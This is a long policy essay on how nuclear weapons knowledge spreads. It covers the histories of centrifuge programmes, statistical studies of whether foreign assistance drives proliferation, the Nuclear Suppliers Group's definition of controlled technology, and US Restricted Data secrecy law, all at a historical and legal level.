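R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly all states could build the basic uranium centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls could stop. He based this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British studies. According to *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview with him, he covered 21 programmes and spoke to technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He thinks the technical barrier gradually disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing tools came to exceed what the machines required.

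Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, summarises Kemp's article in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. According to this summary, thirteen of the twenty states managed without outside help, and several others could have. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) draws on the same article to describe a plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year and fit in a school cafeteria. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it, possibly for as little as $20 million in 2014. By comparison, construction of the wartime plutonium plant at Hanford employed 45,000 people at its peak.

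Australia's centrifuge project began in 1965 with one chemical engineer and one mechanical engineer, and had between three and six researchers during its first three years. It shows how few people could develop a centrifuge, but because they were a research team rather than the staff of a production plant, it doesn't show how few could run a weapons programme.

Teams without foreign engineers could still use foreign knowledge. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, rebuilt the Soviet type at the University of Virginia and described it in an unclassified report in 1960. British engineers used the report, and the head of Iraq's programme later got a copy from an Italian on the original distribution list. Kemp's cases are therefore good evidence that published information and ordinary engineering skill can be enough, but they don't show how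 long a team starting from nothing would need.

As Jenkins explains, Kemp accepts that controls have some use, because they make a state develop the technology itself and spend time on faults, and can keep it from building high-performance machines.

### Bought designs and poor management

Alexander Montgomery argued in *Ringing in Proliferation* (2005) that smuggling networks were less dangerous than many officials feared, partly because buyers of designs and components still lacked the tacit knowledge to use them. Pakistan's experience with weapon design supports him. American officials said that Pakistan took several years to master a proven design it had received from China. One official, quoted by MacKenzie and Spinardi, compared the design to a cookbook, which doesn't guarantee a good cake on the first try. Libya bought centrifuge equipment and weapon drawings from A.Q. Khan's network,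 but still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003.

Jacques Hymans, another political scientist, puts more weight on management. In *The threat of nuclear proliferation*, Hymans (2013) reasons that if technical difficulty decided the outcome, later projects should have been faster and failed less often. Instead, all the dedicated weapons projects that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded when he wrote, and they took longer. The approximate dates in MacKenzie and Spinardi's table give a similar average of 6.7 years for the seven programmes that began before 1970.

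In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans blames rulers in states with weak institutions, who interfere with their scientists and undermine the professional standards that a long technical project needs. His figures fit this explanation, but they would also fit if controls worked, because later projects faced export restrictions, inspections and diplomatic pressure that the early ones had mostly escaped. Ten cases are too few to separate these effects from those of bad management.

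Iraq shows how hard it is to separate a shortage of skill from other causes of delay. Its programme began in the mid-1970s with plenty of money. It bought much of its equipment from Western companies and later had help from German engineers, but it had no bomb by 1991. An Israeli air raid in 1981 had disabled the reactor that may have been its intended source of plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi stress the shortage of skilled people, Hymans stresses mismanagement, and Kemp told MIT News that political and bureaucratic institutions may have held Iraq back. All of them could be right, since people learn less in a badly run programme.

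### Where the accounts conflict

Kemp and Hymans disagree partly because they count different things as success. Kemp counts Italy and Sweden as successes, though they developed centrifuges and never built a weapon. Hymans counts a project as successful only when the state tests a weapon or brings one into service. A state can therefore meet Kemp's standard without coming close to Hymans's.

The technologies also differ in how easily people can learn from failure. In a workshop, an engineer can spin a centrifuge until it breaks, find out why and build another. A nuclear test is expensive, uses scarce material and destroys the instruments closest to the explosion. Weapon designers can practise parts of the process without fissile material, but they can't set off a full explosion to test every new idea. A small team could therefore plausibly learn to make centrifuges fairly quickly while weapon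 designers still depended on a few experienced colleagues.

Kemp's cases and Montgomery's argument are compatible because developing a simple centrifuge teaches a team how it works. A team that buys a more advanced one misses that learning and may not know what to do when it breaks.

Kemp and Hymans do disagree over how many states have trouble running a long research programme. Kemp told MIT News that history offered only one or two examples and that such trouble would stop only a small subset of future proliferators. Hymans thinks the problem is much more common. Their different standards of success explain some of this disagreement, but probably not all, because a state that can make centrifuges may still be unable to organise the rest of a weapons programme.

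The accounts also disagree about the value of delay. MacKenzie and Spinardi hope that a slow programme will give intelligence agencies time to discover it. Kemp considers a secret centrifuge programme enormously difficult to detect, in which case a few extra years may be of no use.

### What a control official could do with this

MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence is a good reason for officials to examine a proposal to send an experienced engineer more closely than a proposal to send a manual on the same subject. This applies most to people who have made weapon components or interpreted test results, and to a lesser degree to reactor engineers and explosives specialists, whose civilian or conventional military work can give them relevant skills.

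Kemp's findings suggest putting less effort into controlling basic centrifuges, which have been public knowledge since 1960, and more into the high-performance machines that controls can still keep out of reach. He also thinks governments should do more to address the security fears and desire for status that lead states to seek weapons. An official who accepts this would value a delay to a programme mainly for the extra time it gives diplomacy.

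Montgomery and Hymans give officials reason not to assume that a state is close to a bomb just because it has bought a design. It would be better to find out who in the country can use the design, whether those people have worked together before, and how much freedom their superiors give them. But a state that starts slowly can still get the bomb, as Pakistan did after taking several years to master the Chinese design.

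## Estimating whether foreign assistance spreads nuclear weapons

The history of a single programme can show what a foreign teacher or a bought design contributed, but not whether states that get help acquire nuclear weapons more often than similar states that don't. Political scientists have tried to find out by comparing most of the world's countries over half a century. They disagree about the effect of civil nuclear cooperation. The evidence on more dangerous kinds of help is stronger, but it depends on very few countries.

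### How the comparisons work

Researchers usually analyse country-years, so Sweden in 1961 is one observation and Sweden in 1962 is another. For each observation, they record whether the country had received a particular kind of help, and whether it then started a weapons programme ("pursuit") or got a weapon ("acquisition"). They usually study the two outcomes separately, because help might lead a state to start a programme without making it more likely to finish.

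Rich industrial countries are more likely than others to have nuclear facilities, and also more able to build a bomb. In a raw comparison, some of the effect of wealth would therefore look like an effect of the facilities. To reduce this problem, researchers control for other differences between countries, usually income per head, industrial capacity, long-running rivalries, alliances with nuclear-armed states, democracy and openness to trade.

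### Help with weapons, material and plants

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) studied what he called sensitive nuclear assistance. He counted a state as a recipient if a capable supplier state helped it design or build a weapon, gave it a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helped it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. He excluded reactors, uranium mining, fuel services and scientific exchanges. He required at least two sources for each case and found twelve recipients between 1945 and 2000.

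His main analysis covers 156 countries and 5,901 country-years. With control variables included, he estimated that sensitive assistance raised a country's risk of acquiring nuclear weapons by 711 percent, to about eight times the risk without it. The standard error he reports implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2.3 to 28 times. When he compared recipients only with closely matched countries, the estimate rose to about thirteen times, with an interval from under 2 to almost 100 times.

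The intervals are wide because so few countries have built the bomb. Nine did so in this period, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. Kroenig's result remains statistically significant if he drops any one of the three, but not if he drops two. His main analysis also has nine explanatory variables for at most nine acquisitions, while statisticians often want about ten events per variable. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size.

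Kroenig also recorded assistance as a yes or no, which hides large differences. France built Israel a reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design and let Israelis observe French nuclear tests. Kroenig contrasts Israel with Egypt, which asked the Soviet Union and China for help and got none. But his list of recipients includes Egypt, because France helped it with reprocessing in 1980, so from that year onwards Egypt counts in his statistics as having received the same help as Israel.

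### What an eightfold risk amounts to

A country's yearly chance of acquiring nuclear weapons can still be small after being multiplied by eight. Kroenig's twelve recipients account for roughly 200 country-years with assistance, counted up to 2000 or until they got a weapon. That leaves about 5,700 country-years without assistance, in which six countries acquired weapons. The yearly chance for an unassisted country was about 6 in 5,700, or 0.1 percent, and multiplying it by eight gives 0.8 percent.

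Most of those country-years belong to states that never tried to build a weapon, so the average is a poor guide to the states that suppliers worry about. Kroenig also ran a separate analysis of the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, covering 398 country-years. Among these, sensitive assistance multiplied the risk by about 4.4, with an interval from 1.1 to 17. Nine acquisitions in 398 country-years would be a little over 2 percent a year, so 2 percent is a reasonable starting estimate of the annual risk for a state that is already trying to build a weapon.

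| | Yearly chance without help | Yearly chance with help | Ten-year chance without help | Ten-year chance with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average country | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1% | 8% |
| Country with a weapons programme | 2% | 9% | 18% | 60% |

The relative effect is smaller for the country with a weapons programme, but help raises its ten-year chance by 42 percentage points, compared with 7 for the average country. These base rates are rough, and the results would be very different at either end of the confidence intervals. At the low end, help would barely change the prospects of a country that already had a programme. Even so, the example shows why a supplier needs to know the recipient's intentions as well as the size of the average effect.

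### Civil nuclear cooperation

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, argued that ordinary civil nuclear help is dangerous too. He collected more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, under which one state would provide another with nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. He said this was true even of help many people consider harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

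Kroenig's data suggest the opposite. He tested whether countries that had ever received foreign help to build a research or power reactor were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. They were less likely to in every version of the analysis, and in some versions the difference was statistically significant. He suggested that the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty might be working, with states giving up the chance to develop weapons in return for civil technology. The next year, Kroenig was one of four critics who responded to Fuhrmann's article in *International Security*, which had published it (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010, *Correspondence*).

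Both results could be correct because the studies measured different things. Kroenig looked at help with reactors and at which countries acquired nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann counted many kinds of agreements and also looked at which countries started trying to acquire nuclear weapons.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, looked at power reactors rather than agreements, comparing countries that had one in operation or under construction between 1954 and 2000 with countries that had neither. The yearly chance of starting a weapons programme was 0.51 percent with a power programme (four starts in 780 country-years) and 0.20 percent without one (eleven in 5,418). The risk was about two and a half times as high with a power programme, but the difference was only about three starts per thousand country-years. If power programmes had no effect, chance alone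 would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

The gap shrank when Miller controlled for income and industrial capacity. Countries with a power programme then had 1.4 times the odds of starting a weapons programme as countries without one, a difference he could not distinguish from no effect. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. The results also depended heavily on Iran, whose power programme was dormant when it began its weapons programme. Without Iran, even the estimate with no economic controls was no longer close to statistical significance.

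Miller found a similar problem when he examined which weapons programmes succeeded. Since 1954, four of the nine countries that sought nuclear weapons while they had a nuclear power programme got them, compared with three of the eight that sought them without one. North Korea is hard to classify because work on its power reactors started in 2002 and stopped a year later. If it counts as having a power programme, the figures become five of ten and two of seven.

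Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power. With so few weapons programmes to study, he could easily have missed a modest effect. His results are better evidence against a large effect than for no effect at all.

Miller thinks power programmes make a bomb technically easier, but that political obstacles offset this. A power programme attracts inspectors and spies, and a country that relies on imported fuel has more to lose from sanctions. In the 1970s Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan all tried to import enrichment or reprocessing technology, saying it was for nuclear energy. In each case the United States at least partly succeeded in blocking the export or tightening the safeguards. Miller argues that a state wanting secrecy would do better without a power programme, and could use simple centrifuges like those in Kemp's histories. If he is right, export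 controls and inspections are part of the reason civil programmes look fairly safe, so his results don't show that governments could safely relax them.

Miller and Fuhrmann disagree partly about what to measure. Miller points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. This is a good objection if the question is whether reactors spread weapons, but a weaker one if the question is about know-how, since a country can send its scientists abroad for training without building a reactor.

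In 2014, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow examined another source of civil help, the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which gives member states training, expert advice and equipment, much of it for medicine and farming. According to Miller, they found that states that received technical aid on the fuel cycle, the chain of processes from mining uranium to dealing with spent fuel, were more likely to proliferate. But a state that already wanted a weapon would have good reason to request such aid.

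### Whether the help is the cause

States that want weapons look for help, so all of these studies have difficulty telling whether assistance led to a weapons programme or resulted from one. Pakistan launched its weapons programme in 1972, and Kroenig dates its first sensitive assistance to 1974, so the assistance may have helped Pakistan succeed but can't explain why it began. Civil programmes can also follow military ones. France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan all began building power reactors after starting weapons programmes. Miller reduced this problem by measuring power programmes a year before the outcome.

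Kroenig's analysis of countries that already had weapons programmes deals with part of the problem, since all of them wanted a weapon to some degree. But some wanted one much more than others, and no control variable measures how determined each country was. Matching doesn't solve this either, because researchers can only match countries on traits they have recorded.

Suppliers also choose whom to help. In a companion article, Kroenig found that states were more likely to give sensitive assistance to a country with which they shared an enemy. Such a country probably already has strong reasons to want the bomb. The Soviet Union helped China from 1958 partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland, a danger that would have given China a reason to build a weapon even without Soviet help. Kroenig controls for rivalry only by recording whether a state had at least one long-running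 rival.

Help that is still secret is missing from the data. Kroenig doubts that this matters much, because secret transfers generally come to light within a few years. If he missed help to countries that got the bomb, he has underestimated the effect of assistance, and if he missed help to countries that failed or never tried, he has overestimated it. Overestimation seems more likely, because historians and intelligence agencies have looked much harder at the countries that got the bomb.

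Some of the published predictors of proliferation are probably coincidences, because there are so few cases and so many possible explanations. Miller cites a 2016 count of more than thirty statistically significant predictors, but he counts only seventeen weapons programmes since 1954.

### What the studies say about knowledge

None of this research isolates the effect of knowledge. All twelve of Kroenig's recipients got help with reprocessing, and six also got help with enrichment. He lists only Israel, Pakistan and Libya as having received a weapon design, and all three also received help with plants, so nobody can use his data to estimate how much a design helps by itself.

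Kroenig thinks knowledge is part of the reason assistance works. In the early 1980s Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant they were helping with was fully operational, and France trained Israeli scientists at its nuclear facilities. But he measured assistance as a whole, so he can't separate the effect of the people from that of the equipment. Alexander Montgomery, who had stressed how much buyers of nuclear technology struggle without tacit knowledge, later argued in a chapter called "Stop Helping Me" that foreign assistance can even hold a programme back.

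Kroenig also counted only knowledge that a supplier state had provided. His list of recipients leaves out the Soviet Union and Britain, although Soviet spies and British veterans of Los Alamos had brought home detailed knowledge of the American bomb. If he had counted that knowledge as help, five of the nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons would have had help instead of three.

Fuhrmann comes closer to the question because he includes training, but the agreements he studies also cover materials and reactors. Miller deliberately avoided the broad question of whether nuclear know-how is associated with proliferation. He considered it nearly circular, since nobody can build a nuclear weapon without some nuclear knowledge.

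The best-supported conclusion from these studies is that help with enrichment and reprocessing plants deserves strict control, including the advice and training that come with the equipment. The studies are much less useful for deciding whether to license a training course or a set of drawings on its own. For that, officials have to rely mainly on the histories of individual programmes.

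## Defining controlled technology in the Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines

*Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) rules for items on the trigger list, defines technology as "specific information required" for the development, production or use of a listed item. This information may take the form of technical data or technical assistance. Officials in the group's 48 governments start with this definition when deciding whether a training course or a set of drawings is controlled. The group explains some of the terms in this definition at length and leaves others undefined.

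### What the words cover

The definition covers information only if it concerns an item on the trigger list, so an official first identifies which item that is. The list covers reactors and some materials for them; plants for reprocessing, fuel fabrication, isotope separation, heavy water production, and uranium or plutonium conversion; and equipment especially designed for any of these. It does not control information about anything else, even if that information could help a weapons programme.

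The guidelines do not define "specific", which could mean either detailed or peculiar to the listed item. The first meaning would cover an exact figure for a centrifuge bearing even when makers of ordinary pumps use the same bearing, while the second would exclude that figure. Neither would cover a general course on rotating machinery.

The group doesn't define "required" either. On a strict reading, it covers only what the recipient cannot do without, which would leave very little to control because hardly any single document is indispensable. An exporter could argue, for example, that nobody needs a particular drawing because there are other ways to make the part. A looser reading covers anything that helps substantially. The difference matters most for advice that saves time, such as a warning that a certain approach always fails. The recipient could manage without it, but in Stewart's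 model it might save several rounds of trial and error.

The guidelines define development, production and use broadly. Development covers everything before production, from design concepts to prototypes and pilot production. Production runs from construction and manufacture to inspection, testing and quality assurance. Use means operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing, so information for any one of these counts. The version that appeared as the IAEA's *Nuclear Transfers* (1995) had "and" instead of "or", so an exporter could have argued that a manual on maintenance alone did not count as information for use.

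The definition covers tacit knowledge because technical assistance includes skills and working knowledge, but it does so awkwardly, by treating skill as a kind of information. A specialist who trains foreign technicians clearly gives technical assistance, but it is less clear whether one who goes abroad and makes the parts alone, without teaching anyone, has transferred any information.

The trigger list covers plants that separate the isotopes of uranium and other nuclear materials, but closely related technology can separate isotopes of other elements for medicine and industry. The NSG asks governments to review their export and secrecy rules for this work, and accepts that some of it will need essentially the same protection as uranium enrichment.

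### As much scrutiny as the item

Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines, technology directly associated with a listed item should get "as great a degree of scrutiny and control as will the item itself". A supplier should therefore set the same conditions for sending centrifuge drawings to a non-nuclear-weapon state as for sending the centrifuge. The recipient government must promise not to use the drawings for a nuclear explosive, have safeguards on all its nuclear material, and accept conditions on passing the drawings to anyone else. The supplier must also satisfy itself that the transfer would not contribute to proliferation. These rules extend export controls to technology, which is not covered by Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

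The guidelines control technology transfers only "to the extent permitted by national legislation", a limit they do not place on equipment. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland claimed this allowance in 1978, and the phrase extends it to all governments that follow the guidelines. A government whose constitution protects academic speech, or whose export law doesn't cover conversations, can therefore control less than others and still follow the guidelines.

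Another paragraph narrows the allowance by calling for suppliers to have licensing regulations and penalties. It sets no minimum for technology, however, so the same lecture might need a licence in one member country but not in another.

### Public information and basic research

Two kinds of information are exempt. The first is information in the public domain, which means it has been made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright does not count as such a restriction, so the information in a published book is exempt even if the book is under copyright.

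The exemption depends on whether the information is available, not on who released it or whether they had the right to. Read literally, it covers a stolen centrifuge drawing once the thief has posted it on an open website, even if the thief broke other laws and a government still treats the drawing as secret.

Whether information is controlled can also depend on when it is shared. A scientist's unpublished result may be controlled until a journal publishes it and exempt afterwards. If the scientist sends the draft to a foreign editor before publication, they transfer information that is not yet in the public domain. The guidelines do not settle whether this requires a licence. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2018) counts academic journals and training manuals among the ways controlled technology is transferred.

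An expert who selects from public sources can also add information that none of them contains. For example, a consultant who tells a client which three of a thousand public papers are correct provides a judgement that is not public. The US government withheld the bibliography of the Nth Country Experiment although every item in it was public.

The second exemption is for basic scientific research, meaning work done "principally" to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim". This test depends on the purpose of the work. Two laboratories might make the same measurement of gas flow in a spinning cylinder, one to understand the flow and the other to improve a centrifuge. Only the first could claim the exemption, even though a weapons programme could use either result.

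Purposes are also often mixed. A company may pay for a study to get a better machine, while the professor doing the work wants to understand the physics. The NSG gives no rule for deciding whose purpose counts. Stewart's readiness levels are a rough guide, since a practical aim is harder to deny at the levels where he placed most contract research than at those for basic science.

### From papers in a crate to training courses

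The definition was much narrower at first. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1978) defined technology as "technical data in physical form" that the supplying country had designated as important to enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plants, or to their most critical components. This excluded training and reactor drawings.

The 1978 text included two partial remedies. For some types of plant, it treated sending a significant fraction of the essential equipment, together with the know-how to build and run the plant, as a transfer of the plant itself. Suppliers were also supposed to be prudent about technology transfers that the main rule did not cover.

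The text was stricter about plants that a recipient later copied. For at least twenty years, suppliers would presume that any new plant of the same type used the transferred technology, and the recipient could not rebut the presumption. If a state received centrifuge drawings and started its first centrifuge plant in 1985, any other centrifuge plant it started before 2005 would need safeguards, even if its engineers could prove they had invented everything in it. The presumption would not cover a gaseous diffusion plant, which is a different type because it separates isotopes by pushing gas through porous barriers.

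This avoided the need to trace what an engineer had learned from whom, because inspectors could identify the process by looking at the plant.

The 1995 guidelines contained a rule on copied plants, but the 2023 guidelines do not. Such a rule is less necessary because the full safeguards that suppliers have normally required since 1992 apply to a copied plant regardless of who designed it, though inspectors still have to know that the plant exists. Recipients also need the supplier's consent to pass on enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water equipment derived from what the supplier sent.

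The 1992 dual-use guidelines (Part 2) defined technology more strictly than the trigger-list guidelines (Part 1). *Pages 80-81 from FCO 177-1350*, an archive's summary of a letter in a British Foreign Office file, records an argument for making the two definitions identical. The letter's writer thought information about trigger-list equipment could matter more to a proliferator than the equipment. The writer also thought the group's new safeguards policy left enough flexibility for existing commitments to give technical aid to the former Soviet states.

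The October 1995 text put this alignment into effect. Technology now covered information about any item on the trigger list, including reactors, as well as training and advice. Suppliers no longer chose which documents counted. The text also contained the scrutiny rule and the two exemptions, in almost the same words as today.

Software came under the guidelines later than technology. The current guidelines cover programs "especially designed or prepared" for the development, production or use of a listed item, and apply the same principles to them as to technology. Because the test is what the software was made for, an ordinary engineering design package is not controlled, even when someone uses it to draw a centrifuge, though the drawing itself is controlled as technology.

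### Enrichment and reprocessing since 2011

In 1978 the NSG asked suppliers to "exercise restraint" over enrichment and reprocessing, and to encourage recipients to accept multinational plants instead of national ones, but it listed no conditions that recipients had to meet. Inspectors and intelligence agencies uncovered several secret nuclear facilities in the 1990s and 2000s, and the United States spent about a decade pressing for firmer rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker?* (2026). The NSG adopted them in 2011.

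A state that wants enrichment or reprocessing plants, equipment or technology must now be a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, comply fully with it, and not be in serious breach of its own safeguards agreement. It must follow the NSG guidelines and have reported to the UN Security Council that it has effective export controls. It must also give the supplier assurances on peaceful use, permanent safeguards and retransfer, and meet agreed security and safety standards.

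The state also needs a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access to information and sites. Until it has a protocol, it can meet this requirement only through safeguards agreements that include a regional system of nuclear accounting approved by the IAEA's board. Argentina and Brazil have such a system.

Even when a state meets every condition for an enrichment transfer, suppliers should avoid, "as far as practicable", giving it enabling technology, meaning the design and manufacturing knowledge behind the equipment. They should also seek terms that prevent the recipient from copying the plant. The recipient can learn enough to install and run the machines safely and to satisfy its regulators, but not how to make them. This could work because, as Montgomery argues, a team that buys machines misses what it would have learned by developing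 them.

The restriction does not apply to reprocessing, the other route to fissile material. It also allows partners in a joint enrichment company to share enabling technology among themselves. Partners can jointly develop processes that nobody had shown to work on a significant scale by the end of 2008, and the restriction does not take effect until they are about to deploy a prototype. The guidelines do not define "enabling", so a supplier has to judge when explaining a fault amounts to teaching design.

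The rule on enrichment levels also changed. Under the 1978 text, a recipient could enrich uranium above 20 percent if the supplier consented. Suppliers should now seek a legally binding promise that neither the supplied plant nor any later plant based on the same technology will enrich uranium above that level, and the text no longer mentions consent.

A nuclear cooperation agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia may test the 2011 conditions. The two countries' energy ministers signed it in July 2026, along with a bilateral safeguards agreement (World Nuclear News, *Saudi Arabia, USA sign nuclear agreements*, 2026). The Arms Control Association objects that the deal could allow Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium up to 20 percent without an Additional Protocol, and that its extra safeguards cover only declared sites where the two countries cooperate. Nephew (2026), in *The Real U.S.-Saudi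 Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*, took a more favourable view after the administration sent the text to Congress in August.

Signing the agreement did not in itself break the guidelines, which apply to transfers. But it would conflict with them if the United States authorised a transfer of enrichment technology while Saudi Arabia still had no Additional Protocol. A bilateral agreement with the supplier is hard to present as a regional accounting system. The guidelines are not binding, however, so the other members could protest against the transfer but not stop it.

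### Five things connected with a centrifuge

Gas centrifuges for enriching uranium are on the trigger list, so each of these passes the first step of the test, but their results on the remaining steps are quite different.

| | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing drawing | Controlled | It is technical data for production |
| Week's training | Depends on the syllabus | Whether the teaching is specific to centrifuges |
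| Published textbook | Exempt | Anyone can obtain it and pass it on |
| Unpublished university result | Uncertain | The purpose of the research |
| Control program | Usually controlled | Whether someone wrote it for centrifuges |

The drawing is the easiest to classify, as it is controlled technology unless its owner has already published it. It is also enabling technology, so a supplier should normally withhold it even from a state that qualifies to buy the machines.

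How a training course is classified depends on what it teaches, which its title may not show. Training in running a centrifuge plant is technical assistance for use, which a supplier may give to a qualified buyer. Training in making the rotating parts is assistance for production, which a supplier should try to avoid giving. A course on general vacuum equipment is probably outside the definition, but it may fall within it if the instructor gives a detailed answer to a student's question about how the material applies to a centrifuge.

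When a textbook's author gives private lessons, the book stays exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover unpublished details that the author adds from experience.

The university result is the hardest to classify. If the researchers wanted to understand how gases behave, they can claim the basic research exemption. If they wanted to raise a centrifuge's output, the result is probably information for development. They could then remove it from control by publishing it without restrictions, if national law allows it.

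A program written to run centrifuges is controlled software, but a standard factory control program is not. The settings that adapt the standard program to a particular centrifuge plant could still count as technical data, and an exporter who checked only the software rule would miss them.

### The Cape Town paper and later changes

Members had worried about teaching long before 2025. *Pages 17-20 from FCO 177-1373* (2023) is an archive's summary of a letter about an NSG working group chaired by the Dutch. The letter seems to date from the early 1990s, soon after the NSG had added dual-use items. It includes a proposal to address training courses and fellowships, and its writer wanted members to discuss possible leaks and compare their national controls.

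In July 2025, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group meeting in Cape Town endorsed a good-practice paper on intangible transfers, in which no physical object crosses the border. The group says the paper is meant to help limit unlicensed transfers of sensitive technology. It was part of a review of all the group's good-practice papers that began in 2022. The group's older *National Practices* page listed four such papers, none of them about intangible transfers.

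The paper advises governments on how to implement controls and does not replace the definition in the guidelines. It may help officials who already have the legal power to license training or electronic transfers, but it cannot create that power.

The group has reported only technical changes since then. In a presentation to the treaty's review conference, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) listed one amendment from its 2025 meeting, to the dual-use entry for turboexpanders, which cool a gas by letting it expand. In April 2026 the IAEA published new editions of both sets of guidelines that include the decisions from 2023 to 2025. Each government may apply a change when the group announces it or wait for the IAEA edition, so some members could apply a 2023 change almost three years before others.

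The group also reviews its enrichment rules every five years. Tropepi (2026) told the conference in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* that the latest review, which members endorsed in 2024, found no need to change the arrangements for new enrichment processes.

### Whether either list reaches weapon design

Neither list has an entry for a nuclear weapon. According to the NSG's account of its rules, which the IAEA published in May 2026, an item belongs on the trigger list if it is especially designed or prepared for processing, using or producing fissile material. A bomb design does not help anyone make or run such an item, so it is not technology under that list.

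According to the same account, the dual-use list covers "weaponisation" as well as the fuel cycle, but its entries are narrow and apply to particular goods. The list controls information on how to make or operate a listed instrument, but not a description of how to combine the parts into a weapon, because that description is not about any single part.

The catch-all control on unlisted items could help, but only if the government knows or suspects the purpose and national law treats a design or a conversation as an exportable item.

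It makes sense that the guidelines omit bomb designs, because they set conditions for peaceful nuclear trade and a supplier should never license the export of a bomb design. States that have such designs protect them mainly through secrecy laws, which apply even when nobody is trying to export anything.

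## Keeping nuclear knowledge secret by law

Officials decide whether information is secret before anyone considers licensing its export, and ordinary export licences cover only information that is not secret. Secrecy is the stricter control, because an engineer may not show secret information to an uncleared colleague, let alone to a customer abroad. But it also keeps information from a country's own scientists and companies, and it achieves little if other countries publish the same information.

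### How Restricted Data works

Congress created the category of Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The first draft would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that this line was hard to draw. In early 1946, news of Soviet spying also made legislators more cautious, and the final act covered nearly all information about atomic energy.

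The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 sets the current definition of Restricted Data, which the Department of Energy gives on its *Restricted Data* page. The definition covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes data that officials have declassified.

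Most American secrets become secret when an authorised official classifies them, but Restricted Data is "born secret", meaning that it is classified from the moment it is created. The notebooks of the Nth Country designers were secret in this way. The Atomic Energy Act gives officials only the power to declassify such information.

The rule applies even to people who have never seen a government document. Suppose an engineer designs a better centrifuge at home from library books. The act does not forbid the work, but it forbids the engineer to share the design with anyone who lacks authorisation. Quist points out that the engineer could also lose the right to keep the design.

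In practice the rule is less automatic than its nickname suggests, and the government has mostly relied on requests. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then ran the American nuclear programme, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine agreed, and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies studying centrifuges with the commission's permission stopped when it asked them to. Since 1998 only the energy secretary or the deputy secretary, acting personally and in writing, can declare privately produced information to be Restricted Data. They first used this power in 2001, for information on a laser method of separating isotopes.

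### Atoms for Peace

By the early 1950s the government had reasons to release more technical information. American companies needed it to build commercial reactors. President Eisenhower, who announced Atoms for Peace at the United Nations in December 1953, also wanted to share industrial know-how with friendly countries.

The 1946 act allowed the commission to declassify data only if publication would not adversely affect national security. The 1954 act changed the test to "undue risk", so officials could accept some risk in return for a benefit. It also added industrial progress and public understanding to the reasons for sharing information. From 1955, companies could get permits to use Restricted Data in civilian business.

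In August 1955, governments presented previously secret reactor research at a United Nations conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. They also described ways of separating plutonium from spent fuel.

Quist attributes these releases to a change in Congress's assumptions. In 1946 Congress assumed that helping a country build reactors meant helping it build weapons. In 1954 it relied on safeguards to prevent reactor assistance from being used for weapons, and implicitly accepted the risk that some recipients would make weapons anyway. That risk was reasonable for reactors, because a country that had to import specialised parts would normally have to accept safeguards on them. It was less reasonable for centrifuges, which a country might build from ordinary industrial equipment.

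### From a Soviet camp to Virginia

The wartime American bomb project tried centrifuges under Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia, but gave up on them in 1944 because they kept breaking down. After the war the Soviet Union put captured German and Austrian specialists to work on centrifuges. One of them was Gernot Zippe, whose report later reached Britain and Iraq. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, the German physicist Manfred von Ardenne got Zippe out of a detention camp in 1946 and took him to an institute at Sukhumi, on the Black Sea, where he worked under Max Steenbeck.

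American intelligence heard about the project early, from another returning prisoner. In his account, published by the National Security Archive (2012), he said he had seen little progress and repeated a colleague's view that industry would probably never use centrifuges. Steenbeck and Zippe's group later made the machine reliable with a few engineering changes. Wellerstein (2012), in *Zippe's Centrifuges*, calls them clever but hardly revolutionary, and doubts that there was a real secret.

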